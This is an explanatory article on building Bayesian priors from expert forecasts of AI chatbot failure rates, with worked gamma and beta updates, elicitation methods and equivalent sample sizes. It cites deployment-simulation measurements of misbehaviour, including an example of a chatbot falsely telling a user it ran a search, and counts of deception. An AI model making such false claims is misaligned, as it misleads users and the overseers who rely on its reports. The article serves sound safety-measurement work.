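# Turning expert forecasts of AI failure rates into Bayesian priors weighted by an equivalent sample size

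## What does a prior add to the estimate of a failure rate?

Bayesian reliability analysis estimates how often a system fails by combining recorded failures with what people knew or believed about the system before the record began. Engineers use it for pumps, missiles and other equipment that fails too rarely for the record alone to give a reliable estimate. The prior is a probability distribution over possible failure rates that represents the earlier knowledge or belief. Analysts often base it on expert forecasts. They ask experts how many failures they expect to see, or how soon, find a distribution that fits the answers, and decide how many real observations it should count for. Companies that deploy AI systems now record failures too, and their safety staff have views about how many to expect.

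### Failures, exposure and the counting rule

A failure is an output or action of a kind that someone has decided to count, such as a chatbot telling a user it has run a search when it has not. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which they are counted. For example, ten failures in 100,000 conversation turns, where a turn is one reply from the chatbot, make a rate of 10 per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses this rate as an example.

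An incident is a failure that caused or nearly caused harm and that somebody detected and confirmed. If one failure in fifty causes or nearly causes harm, and staff detect and confirm half of those, the same chatbot produces 0.1 incidents per 100,000 turns. Two people who agree completely about the chatbot could therefore forecast 10 and 0.1, if one counts failures and the other counts incidents.

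The unit of exposure matters just as much. Suppose the 100,000 turns make up 20,000 conversations. Ten failures in ten different conversations give a rate of 50 conversations with a failure per 100,000, while ten failures in one conversation give a rate of 5. The rate per turn is 10 per 100,000 in both cases. A monthly rate also depends on traffic, and doubles when the number of users doubles, even if the chatbot behaves the same.

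A failure rate also depends on the rule for deciding what counts as a failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 categories of misbehaviour in the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. They used a language model as a "grader", with written instructions for each category, and froze those instructions before comparing their forecasts with real traffic. The grader labelled only the last reply in each sampled conversation, so an earlier lie in the same exchange did not count. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are outputs of this procedure, which they validated but which may be imperfect. Rewriting the grader's instructions halfway through the year would change the measured rate even if the chatbot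 stayed the same. An expert asked to forecast "the rate of deception" without these details must guess at them, and two experts will probably guess differently.

### Updating a prior with a count

Even a careful count leaves the underlying rate uncertain. Two failures in 5,000 turns could easily come from a chatbot that fails 20 times per 100,000 turns or from one that fails 80 times. To describe that uncertainty, an analyst needs a model of how failures arise.

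The binomial model treats each turn as a separate trial with the same probability of failure, p. The probability of x failures in n turns is then

P(x | p) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n turns fail. The usual prior for p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). By Bayes' theorem the analyst multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. The powers of p and of 1 − p simply add, and the product is another beta distribution:

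Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

This new distribution is the posterior. Each failure adds one to a, and each turn without a failure adds one to b, so statisticians interpret the prior's a and b as counts of imaginary failures and successes.

The Poisson model suits exposure that comes in continuous amounts, such as months of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of x failures in exposure t is

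P(x | λ) = (λt)^x · e^(−λt) / x!.

Its usual prior is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), with density proportional to λ^(a − 1) · e^(−bλ), mean a/b and variance a/b². The update is again an addition:

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + x, b + t).

In the beta prior, *b* is the number of imaginary turns without a failure, but in the gamma prior it is the total number of imaginary turns, in which *a* failures occurred. At rates of a few failures per 100,000 turns, the two models give nearly the same answers, and the gamma model is easier to work with.

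Both models assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. Chatbot failures may well violate independence, because a user who finds a prompt that provokes a bad reply can send it thirty times. Those thirty failures carry much less information about the rate than thirty independent ones would.

### How the expert's weight fades

A little algebra turns the mean of the gamma posterior into a weighted average:

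(a + x)/(b + t) = [b/(b + t)] · (a/b) + [t/(b + t)] · (x/t).

Here a/b is the expert's estimate and x/t is the observed rate. The expert's share of the average is b/(b + t), the imaginary exposure as a fraction of all exposure, imaginary and real. (The number of observations a prior counts for in this way is its equivalent sample size.)

Suppose an expert expects 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and the analyst gives that opinion the weight of 5 failures in 50,000 turns. With exposure in units of 100,000 turns, the prior is Gamma(5, 0.5). Suppose also that the true rate is 40 and the observed counts match it exactly. All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns.

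| Turns observed | Failures | Observed rate | Expert's share | Posterior mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 100% | 10 | 3.9 to 18.3 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 40 | 91% | 12.7 | 6.0 to 21.5 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 25 | 17.4 to 33.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 40 | 5% | 38.6 | 35.5 to 41.8 |

After two failures, the estimate still depends almost entirely on the expert's forecast, which hardly matters by 400 failures. In the rows between, the 90% intervals at 5,000 and 50,000 turns both miss the true rate. These intervals are fairly narrow, and nothing in the calculation would warn the analyst that they are wrong.

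The percentages in the table can also make a prior look more harmless than it is. Suppose the same prior is combined with a million turns that contain only 5 failures. The observed rate is 0.5 per 100,000 turns and the expert's share is again 5%, yet the posterior mean is 10/10.5, or about 0.95. That is almost double the observed rate, because the prior adds 5 imaginary failures to only 5 real ones. When failures are rare, a large volume of traffic therefore doesn't protect against a bad prior. The number of observed failures also has to be large to keep the proportional error small.

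A prior for the rate also implies a forecast of the count. This is the prior predictive distribution: the probability of each possible count, averaged over all values of the rate in proportion to their prior density. For a gamma prior and Poisson failures it is the negative binomial distribution,

P(x) = [Γ(a + x) / (Γ(a) · x!)] · [b/(b + t)]^a · [t/(b + t)]^x,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. (A beta prior leads to the beta-binomial distribution in the same way.) Its mean is at/b and its variance is (at/b) · (1 + t/b). The term t/b is the price of not knowing the rate. For the expert above and the next 50,000 turns, the mean is 5 failures and the variance is 10, where someone certain that the rate was 10 would have a variance of 5. The expert's prior puts about 91% of its probability on a count from 1 to 10, against 98% for the person who is certain.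 Few safety staff have an opinion about a and b, but many could tell an analyst whether a dozen failures next month would surprise them.

### What the record can do alone

An analyst without an expert forecast can use a prior that adds as little as possible to the estimate. The most common choice is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data would distinguish one value of the parameter from nearby values. A flat prior on the probability p is not flat on the odds p/(1 − p), so two analysts who use flat priors to express ignorance can reach different answers if one works with p and the other with the odds. Jeffreys' rule gives both analysts the same answer.

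For the binomial model the rule gives Beta(½, ½). For the Poisson model it gives a density proportional to 1/√λ, or Gamma(½, 0), which is equivalent to half a failure in zero exposure. That density does not integrate to 1, so it implies no forecast of the count, but after x failures in any exposure t, the posterior, Gamma(x + ½, t), does integrate to 1. Williams and colleagues used the binomial version to replace each raw rate K/N with the posterior mean, (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that a category with a count of zero would not make the ratio between forecast and outcome infinite.

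With 2 failures in 5,000 turns, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 50 per 100,000 and a 90% interval from about 11 to 111. This interval contains the true rate of 40, unlike the one from the expert's prior, but its ends differ by a factor of almost ten. A team deciding whether to release a model might find an interval that wide nearly useless. An expert whose estimate was near the true rate would have given them as much information as 50,000 turns of traffic.

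Engineers often face records this short. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Navy stock of about 20,000 missiles. The Navy had used 1,940 of them, at ages of up to 18 years, and three of their rocket motors had failed catastrophically at launch. Engineers suspected that repeated heating and cooling had weakened the bond between the propellant and the casing, and the Navy wanted to know what fraction would fail by 20 years after manufacture. The confidence interval for that fraction ran from 2.3% to 99.99%.

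The data were sufficient to estimate the overall proportion of failures. Three failures in 1,940 launches, with a Jeffreys prior, give a 90% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.36%. The effect of ageing was harder to estimate because nobody knew at what age any of the three motors had gone bad. The best-fitting curve also implied that the motors wore out much more abruptly than engineers usually see. Its shape parameter, which governs how steeply the failure rate climbs with age, was 8.1, where values below 4 are normal. Engineers know this normal range before the data come in, and a prior lets the analyst use that knowledge. Even so, Tian and colleagues focus mostly on priors that add little information, because in many of the applications they have met, the analyst needs a choice that is easy to defend.

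### Why nuclear analysts came to use priors

Severe nuclear reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Analysts instead build a probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, could lead to an accident if the systems meant to stop it also failed. Each way a component can fail is a "basic event" with its own rate or probability. The analysts carry the uncertainty about each of these numbers through to the final estimate of risk. They therefore need a full distribution for each parameter, even for components that have hardly ever failed at the plant in question, and a Bayesian posterior provides one.

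The standard reference is the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It covers both generic and plant-specific estimates. Analysts usually take the generic estimate, based on the experience of many plants, as the prior and update it with the plant's own record. They use expert judgement when the wider record is thin too. Nuclear analysts who have only a single best guess can use it cautiously by keeping the stated mean but setting a to ½, as in the Jeffreys prior, so that the guess carries the weight of half a failure. For the chatbot expert, the prior would be Gamma(0.5, 0.05), and after 2 failures in 5,000 turns the posterior mean would be 25 instead of 12.7.

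An analyst estimating a pump's failure rate can draw on decades of records from similar pumps at other plants. AI developers have less to draw on. The traffic that Williams and colleagues analysed ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and already covered four successive deployments. OpenAI does not expect their method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and some of the failures that most worry safety staff may be far rarer than that. For those failures, the staff's own forecasts are an obvious candidate for a prior. However, the forecasters may be badly calibrated, with 90% intervals that contain the truth much less than 90% of the time, and there may be no record to correct them for failures that rarely or never show up. The question is whether an analyst can still turn their forecasts into useful priors, and how many observations such a prior should count for.

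## Why ask experts for outcomes, and how do the answers become a prior?

An analyst who wants a prior for a failure rate can ask an expert about the rate itself ("How likely is it that the chatbot's long-run rate is above 10 per 100,000 turns?") or about failures that somebody could later count ("How many failures do you expect in the next 100,000 turns?"). The first question is about a parameter of the analyst's model, and the second is about an outcome. Statisticians call it "elicitation" when they question a person to obtain a probability distribution. *Experiences in Elicitation* (Kadane and Wolfson, 1998) distinguishes structural elicitation, which asks about parameters, from predictive elicitation, which asks about outcomes.

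### The case for asking about outcomes

Predictive elicitation grew out of the statistician I. J. Good's 1950 proposal that every prior should make sense as the posterior from an imaginary earlier experiment. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) starts from the same principle. In 1967 Robert Winkler turned imaginary data into an interview technique when he compared several ways of questioning people about a proportion. In the method he called "hypothetical future samples", the interviewer asks the expert what they would believe if a new sample came in with a certain result.

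Joseph Kadane and colleagues extended predictive questions to linear regression in 1980. *Assessment of a Beta Prior Distribution* (Chaloner and Duncan, 1983) describes an interactive computer program for the simpler problem of a single probability. Users entered the most likely outcomes in a batch of trials, and the program derived a beta prior and gave them feedback. David Percy, who works on reliability, pointed out in 2002 that deriving a prior from predicted outcomes is easy when the prior is conjugate, meaning that it keeps its form when updated, as beta and gamma priors do. For these priors, a forecast distribution of outcomes determines a and b.

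The main argument for asking experts about outcomes is that they know outcomes, while parameters belong to the analyst's model. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* that someone who does not understand their own data is hardly an expert. A maintenance engineer, for example, has seen pumps fail and knows roughly how long they last, but may never have heard of the distribution the analyst uses to model pump lifetimes.

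This argument is weaker for a failure rate than for a regression coefficient. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, note that some parameters have a clear meaning outside any model, such as the weight of a star. A rate of 5 failures per 100,000 turns is fairly close to that. But a prior also needs a spread, which describes uncertainty about a long-run rate that nobody will observe directly. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, endorse the view that uncertainty about an abstract parameter has meaning only through the uncertainty it creates about observable outcomes. Asking for outcomes also lets an analyst check the expert's accuracy, for example by comparing a forecast of next month's count with the actual count.

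Predictive questions also have drawbacks. The analyst has to tailor them to each task, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as more complex and time-consuming than asking about parameters. *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation* (Bockting, 2026) argues against a blanket rule, because some experts know parameter values from earlier experiments and it would be foolish to ignore that knowledge. According to *Elicitation of Priors for the Weibull Distribution* (2025), reliability engineers commonly mix the two approaches, asking about observable quantities to set the scale of a lifetime distribution but asking directly about its shape parameter, which describes ageing.

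### Why one forecast is not enough

Suppose an expert says that the next turn has a 1% chance of failing. With a beta prior, that chance is the prior mean, a/(a + b), so the answer sets the mean to 0.01 but doesn't determine the prior's weight, a + b. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(100, 9,900) both have this mean, although the second has a hundred times the weight.

The two priors give different predictions for pairs of turns. If the next turn fails, the chance that the one after it also fails becomes (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). This is 1.98% for Beta(1, 99), almost double the original 1%, but only 1.01% for Beta(100, 9,900). A failure raises the estimate much more under Beta(1, 99) because that prior represents less certainty about the rate.

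An analyst therefore needs at least one answer about several turns together. This can be a forecast of a count with a stated uncertainty, or an answer to a "what if" question about how the expert would react to new data.

### From a forecast count to a gamma prior

Suppose the expert forecasts M failures over an exposure t, with variance V. With Poisson failures and a Gamma(a, b) prior, M and V must equal the mean and variance of the prior predictive distribution:

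M = at/b

V = at/b + at²/b² = M + M²/a.

The second equation gives V − M = M²/a. Solving for a, and then using b = at/M, gives

a = M²/(V − M) and b = Mt/(V − M).

Suppose an expert expects M = 5 failures in the next 100,000 turns, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance is V = 25, so V − M = 20, which gives a = 5²/20 = 1.25 and b = 5 × 100,000/20 = 25,000 turns. The expert's opinion then counts as much as observing 1.25 failures in 25,000 turns.

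Subtracting M from V removes the random variation that would remain even if the expert knew the rate exactly. If the rate were known to be 5 failures per 100,000 turns, the count over 100,000 turns would still have a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.24. An expert who expects 5 failures with a standard deviation of 2 is therefore claiming to forecast the count better than someone who knows the rate exactly, and no gamma prior can represent that claim. The formulas make a and b infinite when V = M and negative when V < M.

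The result is very sensitive to the stated standard deviation near this limit. The table shows the priors for an expert who expects 5 failures in 100,000 turns.

| Stated standard deviation | Imaginary failures (a) | Imaginary turns (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no gamma prior | no gamma prior |
| 2.3 | 86 | 1,724,000 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 5,300 |

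Hardly anyone could tell whether their own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2.3 or 2.5, yet the choice changes the weight of the prior by a factor of more than four. If an answer falls in the top few rows, the analyst should probably go back to the expert. The expert may be overconfident, or may have misunderstood the question and described the average count over many months instead of the count in one. Failures may also be more regular than the Poisson model allows, in which case the analyst needs a different model.

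The R package *bayprior* (2026) can make a related mistake easy. It fits a gamma distribution to a mean and standard deviation that the user enters. This is correct if the numbers describe the rate. If they describe a count, part of the spread is Poisson variation, which the package cannot detect. For a forecast count of 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the package gives a = 5²/2.5² = 4, but the correct value is 20.

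### From a "what if" answer to a beta prior

Winkler's hypothetical samples lead to the spread by another route. Let the expert's current estimate of the failure probability be μ, and let n₀ = a + b be the number of imaginary trials in the beta prior, so that a = n₀μ. The analyst asks what the estimate would be after x failures in n further trials. If the expert follows Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

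μ′ = (n₀μ + x)/(n₀ + n).

Multiplying out gives n₀μ′ + nμ′ = n₀μ + x, and collecting the terms in n₀ gives

n₀ = (x − nμ′)/(μ′ − μ).

For example, an expert puts the failure probability at 0.01 and says that 5 failures in 100 trials would move the estimate to 0.02. The equivalent sample size is then n₀ = (5 − 2)/(0.02 − 0.01) = 300, and the prior is Beta(3, 297). Adding the 5 hypothetical failures to the prior's 3 imaginary ones gives 8 failures in 400 trials, or 0.02, which matches the expert's revised estimate.

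The new estimate has to lie between the old one and the hypothetical sample's rate, here between 0.01 and 0.05. An expert who would stay at 0.01 has an infinite n₀, and one who would move to 0.05 has an n₀ of zero. The same formula works for a gamma prior if b replaces n₀, the exposure t replaces n, and μ and μ′ are rates.

*A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* (1988) compared a method based on Good's imaginary results with Chaloner and Duncan's method, which asks experts for the most likely outcomes. In simulations where experts made errors in their answers, Chaloner and Duncan's method appeared more sensitive to those errors. This is modest support for "what if" questions, because the errors came from a mathematical model of how experts go wrong and the same paper proposed the method that did better.

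Elfadaly and Garthwaite use a similar method for the variance of the random error in a linear model, which people find much harder to imagine. In their program, the expert gives a median and then conditional medians, which are the medians the expert would give if certain things turned out to be true.

### What should the analyst actually ask?

The formula for the gamma prior uses a mean and a variance, but those are poor things to ask for. Bockting's review of the literature advises against both. People's judgements of a mean tend to be biased when the distribution is skewed, as failure counts usually are, and few people can interpret a variance. Quartiles are easier. The analyst first asks for a number that the count is equally likely to fall above or below, then asks the expert to split each half in the same way. An expert who answers 1, 4 and 7 failures is describing roughly the prior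 in the example above, with a = 1.25 and b = 25,000. A computer can search for the a and b whose predicted counts have the stated quartiles. (Nicolas Bousquet's method for nuclear components also starts from quantiles.)

The review also recommends against asking experts for extreme percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, because people reason badly about very improbable events and tend to be overconfident about them. This is awkward for AI safety, where improbable events often matter most.

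The analyst can also divide the possible counts into ranges, such as 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 10 and more than 10, and ask for the probability of each. In the "roulette" version, the expert spreads a fixed number of chips over the ranges to show the rough shape of the distribution. The result still depends on which curve the software fits to the chips. In an example from Falconer and colleagues, an online tool fitted a gamma distribution to chips that described a probability, even though a gamma distribution gives some weight to impossible values above 1.

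Some experts find it easier to say how soon a failure will happen than how many there will be. Under a Gamma(a, b) prior, the chance of getting through an exposure t without any failure is (b/(b + t))^a. Let m be the median exposure before the first failure and let q be the upper quartile, the exposure that the first failure has only a 25% chance of exceeding. If R = q/m, a little algebra gives

a = ln 2/ln(R − 1) and b = m/(R − 2).

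If an expert gives even odds of a failure within 20,000 turns and a 25% chance of seeing none in 60,000, then R = 60,000/20,000 = 3. This gives a = 1 and b = 20,000, so the mean rate is again 5 per 100,000. If the rate were known, R would be exactly 2. No gamma prior fits a ratio of 2 or less, just as none fits a variance at or below M.

When equipment ages, its failure rate changes over time, so the analyst needs more answers from the expert. *Elicitation of Priors for the Weibull Distribution* describes an interview for clinical trials that would also work for machines. The interviewer asks the expert to imagine 100 similar patients and estimate the most likely time until only half remain, then the most optimistic reasonable time. Two more questions cover the extra time until only 25 remain. In the worked example, the expert answers 5 months and 7 months to the first two questions. The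 analyst treats these as the mode and 75th percentile of a gamma distribution for the median survival time, which gives Gamma(7.58, 1.32). The answers about the extra time then determine the uncertainty about the shape of the survival curve. However, "most optimistic, yet reasonable" does not clearly mean the 75th percentile, and two experts could easily interpret the phrase differently.

Other methods do not ask experts for summaries. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, proposes asking for example values and a rating of how plausible each one is, then choosing the distribution whose density best matches the ratings. Pitcan calculates that, for the families of distributions in the study, using the ratings improves on the examples alone as long as the ratings' relative error stays below roughly 60%. That is a wide margin, but it assumes that the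 errors are random and not biased in one direction.

### Fitting a prior when no formula exists

The formulas above work because the gamma and beta priors are conjugate. A safety team might want a model in which the failure rate rises as users discover a bad prompt, or in which the rates of several kinds of failure rise and fall together. Such a model has no simple formula connecting the expert's answers to the prior, so the analyst uses simulation.

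The computer starts with a guess at the prior. It draws thousands of failure rates from it, simulates a count for each one, and calculates the same summaries that the expert gave. Suppose the expert's quartiles are 1, 4 and 7 failures in 100,000 turns, and the starting guess is a gamma prior equivalent to 10 failures in 200,000 turns. The simulated quartiles are 3, 5 and 7. The lower quartile is too high, so the computer tries a wider prior and simulates again, repeating this until the gap between the simulated and expert quartiles stops shrinking. The formulas would have worked in this example, but this procedure only requires the computer to simulate the model, and it is the same for a model with ten parameters.

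Hartmann and colleagues built a version of this that also allows for the expert's imprecision. The expert gives a probability for each of several ranges of outcomes. The method treats these answers as noisy versions of the probabilities that the prior implies, and finds the prior that makes the answers most likely. It also estimates α, which measures how closely the best-fitting prior reproduces the answers. A low α is a sign that the model can't represent what the expert believes.

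Five doctoral students in computer science tried the method by giving probabilities for the heights of males at four ages. The aim was to find priors for the parameters of a growth model, and the students also answered direct questions about those parameters. All five said they were more comfortable with the questions about heights. For the one student whose results the paper reports in full, the predictive prior gave an adult height of 174.5 cm, compared with 174.6 cm in a published fit to real data. The prior from direct questions gave 176.2 cm, with far more uncertainty. α was 6.9 for the predictive method and 1.2 for the direct one.

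The same results show, in one case, that sensible forecasts of outcomes can turn into an overconfident prior for a parameter. The published fit put the parameter for the timing of the adolescent growth spurt at 14.6 years. The student's predictive prior put it at 13.4 with a variance of only 0.01, which leaves the published value about 12 standard deviations away. The direct method gave a less accurate estimate, 12.5, but its variance was 0.57, so the published value was only about 3 standard deviations away. Five students estimating heights can't settle how well the method would work for failures.

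Manderson and Goudie (2023), in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, found that very different priors could fit the same expert forecast practically equally well. Their method minimises the mismatch with the forecast but also rewards wide priors, so it prefers the wider of two that fit equally well. This is a sensible default for a safety team, since data outweigh a prior that is too wide sooner than one that is too narrow.

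Bockting's method extends this work by accepting answers about parameters and outcomes together and letting the analyst choose the form of the questions. Bockting and Bürkner's *elicito* (2025) makes it available as a Python package. The evidence for the method comes mainly from simulation studies, and Bockting lists validation on complex real-world cases as future work. Pitcan points out that neither Bockting's method nor Manderson and Goudie's has a proof that its estimates approach the right prior as the expert gives more answers. Mikkola and colleagues found in 2024 that elicitation tools of any kind were still not routinely used in statistical modelling.

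### Can experts give the answers that the formulas need?

A wide forecast can mean that the expert doesn't know the rate, or that the expert knows the rate and expects the count to vary a lot. Bockting writes that an analyst generally can't use forecasts of outcomes to tell these two cases apart. The gamma formula can separate them by subtracting M from V only because it assumes a Poisson model, which determines how much of the variance is random.

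That model fails when users repeat a bad prompt. Suppose failures always arrive five at a time, and an expert knows that there is exactly one such batch per 100,000 turns on average. The number of failures in 100,000 turns then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. The earlier example had the same mean and variance, so the formula would again give a weak prior worth 1.25 failures, even though this expert knows the rate exactly.

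Asking about a longer period can help distinguish an expert who is unsure of the rate from one who expects failures to come in batches. Over a million turns, both expect 50 failures. The first should give a standard deviation of about 45, because an error in the rate affects the whole period. The second should give about 16, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. Counting conversations that contain a failure, rather than individual failures, would also remove much of the problem.

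The opposite confusion happens when experts forget random variation and describe only their uncertainty about the rate. Suppose an expert says "5, give or take 2" and means the long-run average per 100,000 turns. The right prior has a = 6.25 and b = 125,000, which implies a standard deviation of 3 for the count. If the analyst treats the 2 as the standard deviation of the count, no gamma prior exists. With a larger stated spread, the formula would give a prior, and nobody would notice that it overstated the expert's certainty.

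"What if" questions avoid some of this, but they assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Falconer and colleagues describe a well-known error in which people focus on the specific evidence in front of them and ignore how common something is in general. An expert who does this would react too strongly to the hypothetical failures, which would make n₀ too small, while one who revises the original estimate too little would make n₀ too large. Reacting too weakly distorts n₀ more than reacting too strongly by the same amount. In the example with n₀ = 300, the estimate should move from 0.01 to 0.02. An expert who moves only to 0.015 appears to have an n₀ of 700, while one who moves to 0.025 appears to have an n₀ of 167.

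*Design of the experiments*, a supplement to a British study of elicitation in health care, describes a way to measure how far an individual departs from Bayes' rule. Participants learn about a quantity only by watching simulated observations, so the researchers can calculate what each participant ought to believe and compare it with what they say. A safety team could run a small version with invented failure logs before asking experts about the real system.

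An easier precaution is to ask more questions than the formulas need. Mikkola and colleagues recommend this because every answer is imprecise and a compromise between several is likely to represent the expert better. By Bayes' rule, the expert who expects 5 failures in 100,000 turns, with a standard deviation of 5, should raise that estimate to 9 after seeing 10 failures in 100,000 turns. If the expert says 6 instead, the "what if" formula gives b = 400,000 turns, sixteen times the 25,000 that came from the forecast.

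Winkler argued in 1967 that a person has no single true prior, only a set of equally valid ones, so neither figure has to be the true one. But a factor of sixteen is too large to explain this way, and averaging the two figures would hide the problem. The analyst should show the expert both answers and what each implies. A standard deviation of 5 implies about a 13% chance of no failures and a 13% chance of more than ten, while an estimate that moves only from 5 to 6 implies a standard deviation of 2.5. The expert can then say which description is closer to what they believe, or change both answers.

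## What does an equivalent sample size measure?

An equivalent sample size is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. Statisticians also call it the effective or prior sample size. The expert who expected 5 failures in 100,000 turns ended up with a prior equivalent to either 25,000 or 400,000 turns, depending on which question the analyst asked. The equivalent sample size of a beta prior is simple to calculate, but easy to misread when failures are rare.

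### Counting imaginary trials

A Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b trials, because each real trial raises that sum by one. Beta(3, 297), for example, counts as 300.

This reasoning assumes that the expert began with almost no information. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008) make this assumption explicit in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* by treating Beta(a, b) as the posterior from an earlier prior, Beta(c, d), with c + d close to zero. The number of imaginary trials is then a + b − (c + d). An analyst who starts from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), would get 299 trials for Beta(3, 297) instead of 300, a difference that matters only for very weak priors.

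### Failures or exposure?

A gamma prior has two sizes, the number of equivalent failures (a) and the equivalent exposure (b). For the chatbot expert with the Gamma(5, 0.5) prior, these are 5 failures and 50,000 turns.

Published tables usually give only *a* or *b* as the equivalent sample size for each data model. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives *b* for Poisson data, where an observation is a count over one unit of exposure. Morita and colleagues give *a* for exponential data, where an observation is the waiting time until a failure. Both are right, because a new count adds one unit to *b* and a new waiting time adds one to *a*. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) lists both models in one table, but gives 1/*b* as the Poisson size. Its *b* is presumably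 a scale parameter, the reciprocal of the *b* used here. An analyst who missed this difference would calculate an equivalent sample size of 0.00002 turns instead of 50,000.

The equivalent exposure also changes with the unit. For the same expert, it is 0.5 if the analyst counts in hundreds of thousands of turns, 50,000 in single turns and 10,000 in conversations of five turns, but the number of equivalent failures is always 5. Waiting times that end before anything fails don't add to that number. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that, when some waits are cut short, the equivalent sample size for exponential data refers to the number of events, not the number of observations. For example, a team that watches 1,000 pumps for a week and sees two fail has two failures' worth of information about the rate.

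### A definition for other priors

Many priors have no parameter that gives the equivalent sample size directly. For these, *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) defines it as the number of imaginary observations that would turn a vague prior into the expert's prior. Morita and colleagues worked out how to calculate this number.

The analyst starts with a baseline prior that has the same mean as the expert's prior but a enormous variance. For a gamma prior, Gamma(a, b), the baseline can be Gamma(a/c, b/c) with c = 10,000. The analyst then updates the baseline with m imaginary observations, averaging over the data that the expert's prior predicts because their values are unknown. The equivalent sample size is the value of m that makes the updated baseline as sharply peaked as the expert's prior. Morita and colleagues measure sharpness as minus the second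 derivative of the log density at the prior mean. For a normal distribution, this is 1 divided by the variance.

For Gamma(a, b), the curvature at a rate λ is (a − 1)/λ². Observing m units of exposure adds m · a/b failures to the baseline on average, so the two curvatures match when

a − 1 = a/c + m · a/b − 1, which gives m = b(1 − 1/c).

This is practically b. If the observations are waiting times, m of them always add m failures. The condition becomes a − 1 = a/c + m − 1, so m is practically a. The same prior therefore has a different size with a different kind of data, which is why Morita and colleagues define the size for a prior and a data model together.

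They acknowledge that some choices in the definition are arbitrary, such as measuring curvature at the mean rather than the peak. They tried several alternatives and kept the version that best reproduced the sizes statisticians already used in standard cases. That agreement is less reassuring for priors with no accepted size to compare with.

One of their examples is a trial that combined two cancer drugs, gemcitabine and cyclophosphamide. The model for the probability of a toxic reaction had six parameters: two for each drug alone and two for their interaction. The whole prior had an equivalent sample size of 1.5 patients, but the part for one drug had a size of 547.3, the part for the other had 756.8, and the part for the interaction had 0.01.

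These numbers are compatible because the model covers every combination of doses. Doctors had plenty of experience with each drug alone, but there were no clinical data on the two together. An overall size of 1.5 suited a trial planned for 60 patients, since the data would soon outweigh the prior. Morita and colleagues recommend showing experts the separate sizes too. If a doctor's opinion of one drug came from trials with about 100 patients, a size of 547 would be a good reason to revise the answers. A safety team might similarly know a lot about a chatbot's failures when it searches the web or runs code, but very little about its failures when it does both.

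Averages over many parameters can also mislead in planning. *What is your Prior Worth?* (Arena, Waldorp and Marsman, 2026) studies network models, in which each parameter describes a link between two variables. In one example with a prior based on 100 observations, the data outweighed the prior overall after 117 new observations, but outweighed it for every link only after 148.

### Does the size add up?

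If a prior is worth 50 observations and the analyst collects 100 more, the posterior should be worth 150 on average. Neuenschwander and colleagues call this requirement predictive consistency. The average is over the data the prior predicts, so the requirement does not assume that the prior is correct.

They tested several methods on normal data with a Student-t prior, which resembles a normal distribution but gives more probability to extreme values. The table shows the results for one such prior. Subtracting the number of real observations from the posterior's equivalent sample size should give the prior's equivalent sample size. The variance-ratio method compares the variance of a single observation with the variance of the prior.

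| Method | Prior size | After 10 observations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 33 | 48 | 62 | 67 |
| Morita and colleagues | 133 | 110 | 83 | 70 |
| Neuenschwander and colleagues | 67 | 67 | 67 | 68 |

Under Morita and colleagues' method, the prior counts as 133 observations before any data are collected, but only 83 after 100 real observations. A team that used the first figure to decide how much data to collect would collect too little.

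The measure that passes is the expected local-information-ratio. For each value θ of the parameter, the analyst divides the curvature of the log prior, i(p(θ)), by the Fisher information in one observation, i_F(θ). The size is the average of this ratio over the prior:

size = E[i(p(θ)) / i_F(θ)].

The proof that it always passes starts with the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the posterior's curvature at θ is the prior's curvature plus the data's, which averages N · i_F(θ) for N observations. Dividing by i_F(θ) leaves the prior's ratio plus N at every θ. Averaging the posteriors over the data that the prior predicts gives back the prior, so the expected posterior size is exactly the prior size plus N. Morita and colleagues' method fails because it uses the curvature at only one point, the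 mean, which moves when data arrive.

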